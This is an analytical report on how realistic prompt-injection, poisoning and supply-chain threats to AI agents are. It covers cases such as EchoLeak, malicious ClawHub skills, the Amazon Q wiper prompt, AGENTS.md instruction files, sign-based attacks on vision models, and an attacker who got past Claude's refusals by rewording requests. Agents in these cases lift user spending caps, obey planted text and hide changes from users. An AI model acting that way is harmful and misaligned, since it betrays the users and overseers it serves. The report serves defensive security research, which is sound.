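Much of what people call "real-world" prompt injection is the work of researchers who attacked a real product and reported the flaw. EchoLeak is the best-known example. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, leak internal data to an outsider. The user didn't need to click on anything. When they asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, it wrote a reply containing an image link, and the user's browser sent the data out by loading the image.

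Aim's researchers phrased the email as if it were addressed to its human recipient, which got it past a filter meant to catch injections. They also needed weaknesses in how Copilot handled links and in which addresses the browser was allowed to contact. As in the Cline attack, the injection was of little use without faults in the surrounding software. Microsoft fixed the problem and said that no customers had been affected. In a 2025 paper, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system. Copilot is a real product, but no real attacker was involved, so the claim would fail the test that Raff and colleagues apply to such claims.

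A more recent demonstration used fake error reports. Many websites use a service called Sentry to collect reports when their software crashes. Each site contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers submit these reports, so anyone can submit a false one. In June 2026, the company Tenet Security showed that a false report could include instructions that looked like Sentry's own advice (Muncaster, *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, 2026). A coding agent asked to fix outstanding errors would read the report and run the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

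Tenet reports a success rate of 85% across popular coding agents, confirmed the flaw on more than 100 real targets, and found 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept false reports. The last figure counts organisations exposed to false reports, not victims, and includes any whose developers don't let an agent read error reports. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in large numbers. But the required access is realistic, because the attacker needs only a key that Sentry's documentation describes as safe to publish.

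Such demonstrations are now frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four in ten days in July, including attacks on Anthropic's Chrome extension and an agent's memory. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found in November that nine of ten frontier models would lift spending caps users had set. These demonstrations are good evidence of what an outsider could do to these products, but not of how many outsiders have tried.

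### Planting text in training data

An attacker can also publish text that a developer will later collect to train a future model. The usual aim is a backdoor that responds to a chosen trigger. Researchers used to describe the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. The survey by Grosse and colleagues showed that many papers assumed a share that few real outsiders could control.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the percentage of poisoned training data may be the wrong measure. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained a trigger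 phrase followed by random gibberish, and the researchers tested whether the phrase made the trained model produce gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Let *D* be the number of documents in the training set and *n* the number an attacker has to plant. If a backdoor required a fixed share *p* of the data, the attacker would need

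*n* = *pD*,

so every increase in the size of the training set would make the attack harder. If *n* is roughly constant, the required share is *n*/*D*, which shrinks as the training set grows. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, which came to about 260 billion tokens. If the attack had needed even 0.1% of that larger set, the attacker would have had to plant around 155,000 documents of the same length.

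This makes ordinary outsiders look like realistic attackers, because a single person can easily write 250 web pages. A threat model based on percentages could dismiss poisoning as a concern only for insiders, since no ordinary outsider controls 10% of a large developer's training data. One operator in the collection that Khodayari and colleagues assembled had put the same instruction to AI systems on 540 pages of one site. A developer therefore has to consider whether any source it collects from would accept a few hundred documents from a stranger. For a model trained on the open web, at least one almost certainly would.

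Getting the documents into the training set is still an obstacle, because developers filter what they collect and remove near-duplicates, which would probably eliminate most of those 540 pages. But earlier work suggests that an attacker can get past the collection stage cheaply. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned images. That share sounds negligible by the older standard, but it amounts to about 40,000 images. Images and text may need different numbers of poisoned examples, so this doesn't prove that a backdoor would have worked, but it shows how much an attacker's apparent strength depends on which measure is used.

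The 2025 experiment is also far from demonstrating an attack on an agent. Its backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is much easier than making them call a particular tool with particular parameters. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests, but they didn't test agents. The largest model in the pretraining experiment was small compared with current commercial models, and a developer's later training might weaken or remove a backdoor. The attacker would also have to get the finished agent to read the trigger, although this would take only one message if the agent reads email.

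## Attackers who supply a plugin, package or instruction file

An attacker who emails an agent needs the model to mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, but one who supplies a plugin doesn't, because the user or the agent has already decided to trust the plugin. Any code in the plugin can bypass the model, and the agent is supposed to follow the plugin's instructions, so training a model to ignore strangers' instructions may not help.

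This attacker's main difficulty is getting the component onto the victim's machine. Publishing a new component may take only a free account, but people then have to choose to install it. Altering a component that thousands of people already use avoids the need to persuade them, but usually requires a stolen password or a flaw in how the software reaches its users.

### Malicious skills in the OpenClaw marketplace

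ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions that give an agent specialised knowledge. The folder may also contain scripts. OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on other people's machines, can load skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that in early 2026 any GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

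Attackers began uploading malicious skills on 27 January. By 2 February the security company Koi had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%, according to Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills in Major Supply Chain Attack*. Koi linked 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, according to Underhill's (2026) *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. The skills posed as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. They spread malware that included password stealers, keyloggers and backdoors, according to SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills*. Some contained instructions for the agent to download and run the malware.

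Other counts differ widely. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites an early Bitdefender analysis that found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it examined. VPN Central reports 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, 677 of them from one account. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) mentions a later study that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, more than half of them from one attacker. The studies probably used different definitions and covered different marketplaces, but in several of them a few publishers supplied most of the malicious packages.

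All of these figures are counts of skills, not victims. VPN Central reports that many of the skills stayed online after the first removals and had thousands of downloads, but a download doesn't prove that an agent ran the malware.

### Altered versions of trusted software

In July 2025 an attacker who apparently started with no special access added code to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the attacker proposed changes to two public code repositories, which anyone can do. A GitHub token in the project's build system had overly broad permissions, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), and the attacker used it to add the code, which went into the next release automatically.

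The added code contained a prompt directing Amazon Q to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so no customer lost anything. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that figure covers the whole period since its launch, and fewer users would have received the altered version.

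The attack on Nx a month later did much more damage. Nx is a tool for building software, with about 4 million downloads a week according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). The attacker got in by submitting a specially worded title, as in the Cline incident, but this title exploited an ordinary scripting flaw rather than a language model. According to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*, this gave the attacker a token for publishing on npm, which they used to release eight malicious versions. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the versions were available for just over five hours from 26 August.

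Installing one of these versions ran a script that stole passwords and keys. The script also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's machine, started them with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them to search for sensitive files. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,700 affected users and 20,000 stolen files. The attackers then used stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public. These totals don't show how much the agents found and how much the script collected by itself.

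On 29 October 2026, an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The code sent the attacker details about the user's computer and tried to set up remote access, but the remote access step failed on most machines because it needed administrator privileges. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the altered version came from Anthropic's verified account and that Cursor installs updates automatically by default. As of 2 November, neither company had explained how the attacker published it. The code ran as soon as the extension loaded, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the attack.

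### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

AGENTS.md is a text file that developers put in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there. In October 2026, Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder. *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes it as a long document that looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

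The company couldn't establish how the file got there. It showed that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody knows whether an attacker used that route against this customer. In a BleepingComputer test that David cites, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking but displayed a notification, and Brave asked for approval.

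The file worked in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts to attack Codex, though most of these tests used a harmless program in place of the malware. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex follows the file only if the user has already worked in that folder, and that it refuses a short request to install the package. The attacker therefore still had to make the instructions look reasonable, even though the agent was built to obey such a file.

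The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code, which led the agent to send its traffic to their server in about half of the tests, exposing the user's login token. This was a demonstration, as no one had found such a file on a customer's machine. Both success rates also assume that the user starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers do this, but the figure is its own and it sells protection against such attacks.

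Attackers can also prepare a folder and persuade the victim to open it. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a fake coding challenge with a settings file that could download and run the attacker's code when a developer opened the project. Google linked the challenge to a known group of attackers, and it closely resembled campaigns often attributed to North Korea.

The attackers in these cases had very different degrees of access:

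| Case | What the attacker could write | Did a model have to cooperate? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skills | New skills, using an ordinary account | Yes, where the skill told the agent to fetch the malware | Malware in circulation, number of victims unclear |
| Amazon Q | The product's source code, using an exposed token | Yes, to carry out the deletions | None, according to AWS |
| Nx | New versions of a popular package, using a stolen token | Only for the agents' file search | More than 1,700 users affected |
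| Claude Code extension | A new version under Anthropic's name | No | Computer details sent to the attacker, at most 5,000 users affected |
| AGENTS.md | One text file, by an unknown route | Yes | None, because security software blocked it |

### Demonstrations by researchers

Marketplaces try to prevent plugin authors from replacing reviewed code by tying each plugin to an exact version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four major coding agents requested the approved version but didn't check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. If the agent updated its plugins automatically, the attack worked without any action by the user.

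This is a powerful attack, but the attacker first needs control of a plugin that people have installed. The main version also requires the plugin to be hosted somewhere other than GitHub, because GitHub rejects the misleading names that this version relies on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September, while Microsoft had released no fix for GitHub Copilot and Google was retiring its affected product. AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace for agent plugins, calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Amazon Q attack a year earlier.

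Controlling a popular plugin may be easier than it sounds. AIR says it published its own malicious skill in an earlier experiment and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

Tool-description poisoning requires control of a server that the agent connects to. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which an outside server supplies a list of tools and a description of each. The harness puts these descriptions into the model's context, so the server's operator can include instructions that affect what the agent does with its other tools. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description led Cursor's agent to read private keys from the user's computer and pass them to the tool. An operator can also supply a harmless description at first and change it after the user approves the tool.

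A description works only if the model follows it, but an attacker who gets a user to run their server software can often put the malicious behaviour in the code instead. For example, the Postmark connector's code leaked messages by blind copy.

An attacker's component can also create another. NVIDIA demonstrated a software library that checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's programs without mentioning the change. A developer who read only Codex's summary wouldn't have learned about the delay.

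### Which benchmarks grant component access

AgentDojo's attacker can't change the agent's tools or their descriptions, so a low attack success rate there is weak evidence that an agent can withstand a malicious plugin.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li et al., 2026) uses AgentCanary, a benchmark that includes poisoned skills. The attacker has already altered a skill, plugin or tool when the test begins, and the user then gives the agent an honest task. The paper's defence, which an AI system revises after studying its failures, reduced the attack success rate for poisoned skills to 10.2%. Like AgentDojo's rates, this figure covers only attacks that have already reached the agent. It excludes the chance that a user installs a poisoned skill, which depends on the marketplace and on how people choose skills.

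Ruan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't modify the harness. That assumption is reasonable for a skill from ClawHub, but too optimistic for the Amazon Q attack, where the attacker changed the product's own code. A filter or permission check in the harness offers little protection against someone who can edit the harness. Operating-system permissions, or a sandbox that the agent can't control, could still limit the damage.

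### Are these ordinary supply-chain attacks?

Attackers tampered with software packages and browser extensions long before anybody used AI agents, so one could reasonably argue that these cases need no new threat model. Most of the attacks could have worked without an agent. The altered Claude Code extension would have worked just as well as an extension for any other product. The compromised Nx package would still have stolen passwords and keys, and the Amazon Q attacker could have written the deletion commands as ordinary code. However, the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder would have been harmless without an agent to read it.

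An agent can carry out instructions in plain text much as a computer runs a program, and many existing protections aren't designed for this. Operating systems prompt for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill containing instructions, presented as maintenance, for agents to send passwords and keys to an outside address without telling the user. The skill had been active for nearly two months, and no security scanner had flagged it.

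Malware can also use an agent that is already on the victim's machine. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the use of agents in the Nx attack to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted software that is already installed. The attacker can describe the files they want in a sentence instead of writing a program to find them. Unit 42 says that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, without a conventional exploit.

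The agent may even choose the malicious component. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant, Google's security company, reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active coding assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. After the package was installed, malware stole credentials and source code, and the attacker released a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories. An attacker might not need to hijack a session. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in documentation for AI agents on 120 domains. A criminal who claimed one could supply code to agents that followed the documentation.

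An attacker who depends on the model also faces the risk that it may refuse. Claude Code refused in about half of Forever Security's tests, while ordinary code runs unless it has a bug or something blocks it. An attacker who can already run code therefore has little reason to rely on an agent, except to save effort or avoid detection. Making models more resistant to malicious instructions should help most against skills and instruction files that contain only text. For packages and extensions, developers still need the usual protections, such as limited publishing tokens, version checks and a delay before automatic updates.

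Attackers can also write third-party code that targets an agent inspecting it before installation. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, built a demonstration attack that targets Claude Code and Codex while they search such code for vulnerabilities. An agent doing this work should run in a sandbox without access to the developer's passwords.

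## Attackers who change the physical surroundings

An attacker who changes the physical surroundings has to put an object in front of a particular camera and cannot guarantee a good view of it, whereas a malicious skill can reach thousands of agents from one upload. An email arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, but a printed sign reaches the model as a patch of pixels whose size and sharpness depend on the camera's position.

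### Distance, angle, light and being seen

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured these effects with an unmanned ground vehicle. It sent its camera images to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, and the model replied with driving commands. The researchers put printed instructions on bags, books, posters and screens. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the word that the text asked for. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

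| Condition | Favorable | Intermediate | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 93% at 1 m | 82% at 3 m | 36% at 5 m |
| Viewing angle | 93% from the front | 69% at 45° | 12% at 60° |
| Blur from rough ground | 93% with none | 78% when moderate | 30% when strong |
| Light | 98% by day | 98% at dusk | 95% at night |

At a 60° viewing angle, none of the six models tested followed the text more than 31% of the time, although the paper calls the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Human volunteers gave the same text a middling legibility score, so a sign that people can still make out may fail against the model. A larger sign works from farther away but is easier for people to notice.

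Attacks on smart glasses showed a similar pattern, with lower success rates. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put up printed text in rooms, took more than 200 photos there with Meta's glasses, and asked 12 models about the photos. Distance had the largest effect of the factors they varied, which included light and viewing angle. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B followed the text 67% of the time at 1 m and 29% at 2.5 m, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero. GPT-4o looks much safer here than in the vehicle test, partly because the criterion for a successful attack was stricter. For example, when the text gave a false direction, the attack counted only if the model repeated it without mentioning the sign as its source.

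People near the camera may also read the sign and remove it. Li and colleagues also tried text in a language the wearer doesn't know, and fluorescent ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. Both make the sign less obvious, but somebody still has to go there and put it up.

### Stickers on stop signs

In 2018, before agents could read signs, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed patterned stickers that made an object detector miss a stop sign. They had the detector's weights and reported that the stickers worked 63.5% of the time, but only 18.9% of the time on a different detector. The stickers became a standard example of how fragile driverless cars might be, although the detectors came from research rather than from cars on sale.

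In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars, all recent models from brands that sell well in the US. The cars' software is secret, so they used transfer attacks, tuning the 2018 attack and two later ones on public detectors. They drove towards the altered signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

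The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and practice detector, running each three times. Only two combinations worked, both hiding a stop sign from the same car, and they succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar detector.

The researchers suspect that one product feature, which the paper calls spatial memorization, explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Because a car with this feature needs to recognise a sign only once during the approach, a fake sign has to work only briefly, but stickers that hide a real sign have to work throughout the approach.

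Earlier papers had averaged an attack's success over all the camera frames, which ignores this difference. The new measure divides the approach into *m* stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If *q*₁ to *q*ₘ are the attack's success rates in those stretches, the chance of hiding a real sign is

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ,

and the chance of making the car accept a fake one is

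1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₘ).

If both attacks succeed 50% of the time in each of five stretches, the old average is 50% for both. Under the new measure, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the fake sign about 97%. When the team reproduced the 2018 stickers with full access to the detector, they almost always worked beyond 20 m but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 m. The stickers averaged 56.8% under the old measure but scored 6.6% under the new one.

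The formula probably underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed. It multiplies the rates as if the result on each stretch were independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at one distance is likely to fool it a little closer too. Memory also can't fully explain the cars' resistance, since the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. Attacks transfer poorly between unfamiliar models, which also protects closed language models and could account for many of the failures.

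The team also did not test fake signs on the cars. The evidence that fake signs are easier than hiding attacks comes from research detectors, where one method's fake signs scored 64.2% after transfer and its hiding attack scored 12.4%.

Other sources of information, such as a map, could give a car more protection, because the map would still show a stop sign whatever the stickers did to the camera image. But of the 13 leading brands that advertise sign recognition, 12 mention only the camera on their websites and in their manuals. These tests couldn't have measured the benefit of a map because the rooftop signs were temporary and not on any map.

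### Signs that an agent can read

Ordinary words can mislead a vision-language model, so the attacker doesn't need a strange pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on simulated drones, a driving system and a small robotic car. In the robotic car test, a second vehicle blocked the way and the model was supposed to order a stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in about 4% of cases. A printed sign with an instruction to proceed raised the rate to 88% when attached to the obstacle and 92.5% when placed nearby. For InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with it nearby.

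GPT-4o sometimes noted that the car might hit something but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers scored the model's answers to photos from the car's camera, so these rates don't measure collisions. They also ran complete drone flights in a simulator, where a sign made the drone land on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

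To prepare the signs, the attacker needed to query the target model and know its system prompt, but didn't need its weights. A language model proposed phrases and learned from the target's replies, and a search then chose the colors. Using the weights didn't significantly improve the results. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, the best phrases succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colors and 73% in the colors chosen by the search.

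Signs tuned to a single image of a landing site succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% of the time on new ones. A sign tuned on several images at once succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones, so knowing the exact camera view added only 13 percentage points. A real attacker rarely knows where a drone will be when it takes its picture, so the 71% figure is more relevant.

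Ling and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less access, who can't query the target and knows little more than the system's name. The attacker asks a language model for many candidate texts addressed to that name, then uses an open-weight vision model to find the one easiest to read in a scene. Signs chosen this way succeeded 80% to 98% of the time on the vehicle, though the models tested are now old. The name matters, because in a small trial four models all ignored text addressed to somebody else.

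The simplest attack needed no preparation on a model. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, wrote 20 short notes and placed each beside baskets of plastic fruit and vegetables that a robot arm was supposed to sort. Across 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like generic labels never worked, but those written as if from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command the robot had received.

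An attack's success could depend on whether the operator happened to give a suitable command. Notes that replaced the sorting rule always failed if the operator had not stated a rule, but succeeded 38% of the time on Gemini if the operator had. The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of all successful attacks, so the models had read it and treated it as a legitimate order.

None of the four experiments required the target's weights:

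| Experiment | Used to prepare the sign | Known about the target | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, robotic car | Queries to the target model | System prompt and type of scene | Driving commands based on photos |
| Ling and colleagues, ground vehicle | Open-weight models | The system's name | Words in the navigation output |
| Li and colleagues, smart glasses | Model queries with digital images | Type of place, but not the user's question | Answers about photos |
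| Samarakoon and colleagues, robot arm | Nothing | The sorting task | Plans based on photos; the arm never moved |

Some papers study physical injection without placing anything in the physical surroundings. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserts the words of an imagined sign directly into the robot's list of observations, and describes its success rates as an upper bound. Such a test can show that a model would obey the text, but not whether a camera could read it from across a room.

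Covering up all text before the model sees the image stopped all the robot-arm attacks, but it would be a poor solution for a robot that has to read medicine labels or a car that has to read road signs. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), which used edited street photos, a driving model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. In another, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. An agent on a public street has to act on some strangers' signs and ignore others.

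### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. A car disabled this way stayed where it was until a technician came to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. By September, Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reported dozens of incidents over a few months.

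A reporter from Mission Local followed the group one night in July, when four people on bicycles targeted three cars. They did not need model weights, queries or a computer. Placing a cone on the hood also avoids the distance and angle problems that make signs unreliable. The activists could see immediately whether it had worked and could try again on the next car. Their main risk was being caught. They spoke to reporters anonymously because, according to KQED, it was unclear whether coning was legal.

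The activists attacked availability by stopping the service, and wanted publicity for their campaign against the expansion of driverless taxis. This was not prompt injection, because the cone gave the car no instruction. The case meets the test that Raff and colleagues apply to supposedly real-world attacks, since it happened outside academia and the activists meant to disrupt the service. But it shows only that the cone worked in 2023, not how often people have interfered with driverless cars since, or whether the same trick would still work.

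### Why there are so few documented cases

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large general-purpose models, but there is much less public documentation of malicious physical attacks. In one of the clearest cases, the San Francisco cones, the attackers used none of the techniques tested in the experiments above.

Sticker attacks on road signs are probably rare because few attackers have a motive to try them. Targets are plentiful, since at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US offer sign recognition. But somebody who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, which works on people as well as cameras. Stickers that fool cameras take more skill, affect only the cars that pass, and make no money. Criminals may also find it easier to bypass the camera, as the two tax fraudsters in China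 did when they fed synthetic faces directly into a facial recognition system.

The lack of real-world cases involving agents that read signs is weak evidence of what will happen once robots run by vision-language models handle valuable goods in public. Most of the experiments used simulators, photos or laboratory vehicles, and such robots are probably still uncommon in places where strangers can leave notes for them. Smart glasses are already on sale, but an attacker gains little by misleading a random wearer.

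Some attacks may also go unreported. An attacker can remove the sign afterwards, and when a car misses a stop sign, it looks like an ordinary error. Someone whose glasses gave a wrong answer may never find out why. The cones became well known because the activists filmed them for an audience, but an attacker who wanted to steal something would try to leave no trace.

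## Whether to assume the strongest attacker or the likeliest one

The activists with traffic cones didn't need to know how a driverless car works, and most other documented attackers also used simple methods. Many researchers nevertheless test defences against an attacker who knows the design and has almost unlimited computing power. Their argument has four steps:

1. Attackers will find out how the defence works.
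2. They can study it before choosing an attack, because the defender has to act first.
3. Today's attackers use the cheapest method that works, so their simple methods don't show the limit of what they could do.
4. Researchers should therefore test a defence against the strongest attacker.

This approach is called worst-case threat modelling. The main alternative, cost-based threat modelling, considers which attacks would be worth somebody's while.

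### Will attackers find out how the defence works?

In 1883, the linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, including one that the system should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher's security should depend only on its key, and that designers should treat everything else as public. They don't have to publish the design, but the cipher has to remain secure if somebody else does.

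The company behind the email assistant should therefore assume that attackers know its filters, tools and system prompt. It doesn't have to assume that they know a user's password, because the principle is to assume that attackers know a system's design, but not its key.

Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be easy to change, and Petitcolas generalises this to a rule that any system should have few secrets that are easy to replace. Unlike a password, a system prompt doesn't work as a key under this rule, because every customer's assistant uses the same prompt and the company would have to retest the product after each rewrite.

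MELON, a defence against prompt injection, depends on a weak secret: the substitute task it gives the agent when it runs it a second time. It raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs. But an automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% with full information.

An attacker who knows everything about the product's design still doesn't know what a particular user will ask. But the request is easier to guess than a good secret key, because many people ask for the same few things. A tester could reasonably withhold the exact request and let the attacker guess it.

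### Who moves last?

An attacker can study a finished defence, while its designer has to prepare for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Eykholt and colleagues object that the defender in research papers can usually act only once. The operator of a real system can watch for suspicious queries, block accounts and change the defence.

In a test on image classifiers, a query-only attack on a model trained to resist such attacks succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. The researchers then added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if any were nearly identical. With the detector in place, the attack succeeded before being caught in only 13 trials. Attackers could get around the detector by sending harmless images between attack queries, and with enough of them they succeeded almost every time. But they had to pay for the extra queries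 and guess how far back the detector looked.

This protection works only against attackers who practise on the defender's own service rather than on a downloaded model. Attackers can also use a language model to reword every attempt, which would probably make near-duplicates harder to spot.

Defenders also have to use their chances to respond later. Cline, for example, left its issue-reading agent exposed for more than five weeks after a researcher reported the flaw.

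### What do simple attacks show about attackers?

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a real attacker chooses the easiest way to reach their goal. Simple attacks are therefore evidence of how strong the defences are, as well as how skilled the attackers are. If the email company blocks simple injections, some attackers will move on to the next easiest method.

Some attackers will give up if an attack takes too much effort, which supports cost-based threat modelling. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack will succeed with enough resources, and that the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources required. They see value even in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* similarly recommends defences that take far more effort to overcome than to build.

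How much protection a cost provides depends on whether the attacker pays it once or for every victim. Suppose an injection costs *F* to develop and *c* to send to each of *n* people. If it succeeds with probability *s* and each success is worth *g*, the attacker makes a profit when

*sg* > *c* + *F*/*n*.

The development cost per victim, *F*/*n*, shrinks as the number of victims grows. Suppose a malicious email costs $10,000 to develop and one cent to send, and earns $200 from one recipient in a thousand. It would lose money on 10,000 recipients but make about $9,000 on 100,000. Raising the development cost therefore protects a company's in-house assistant much more than a product with millions of users.

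Attackers need computation mostly to develop an attack, which helps explain why researchers give defences little credit for requiring more of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write that a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also test whether a defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break. But they accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty if, as in cryptography, breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

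Some of an attacker's work can't be reused across victims, such as finding out who approves invoices at a particular company or putting a sign in front of a particular camera. Weak defences can also stop attackers who won't make the effort to get past them. Nasr and colleagues broke every injection detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

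### Is expertise still scarce?

Attackers might also use only simple methods because they lack the skill for anything else. But lack of skill is a less reliable limit now that AI agents can do much of the technical work.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who broke into a server and ran stolen copies of coding agents on it. The server's owner found the files and gave the researchers the full set, which contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and records of breaches of at least 14 companies.

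Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often typed only a vague instruction such as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. He usually claimed to be doing an authorised security test. The logs recorded only ten policy violations, and he got around most of them by rewording his request. He also asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, which suggests he had little experience of crime. The logs contained no confirmation that he had made any money.

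The case shows that someone with little apparent skill can now carry out intrusions that used to require more. A threat model can no longer rule out an attack just because most people couldn't write the code for it. OALABS notes that the AI models used were at least one generation behind the best available, and expects that less restrictive models could do the same work. So stricter refusals by one developer probably wouldn't restore the old skill requirement.

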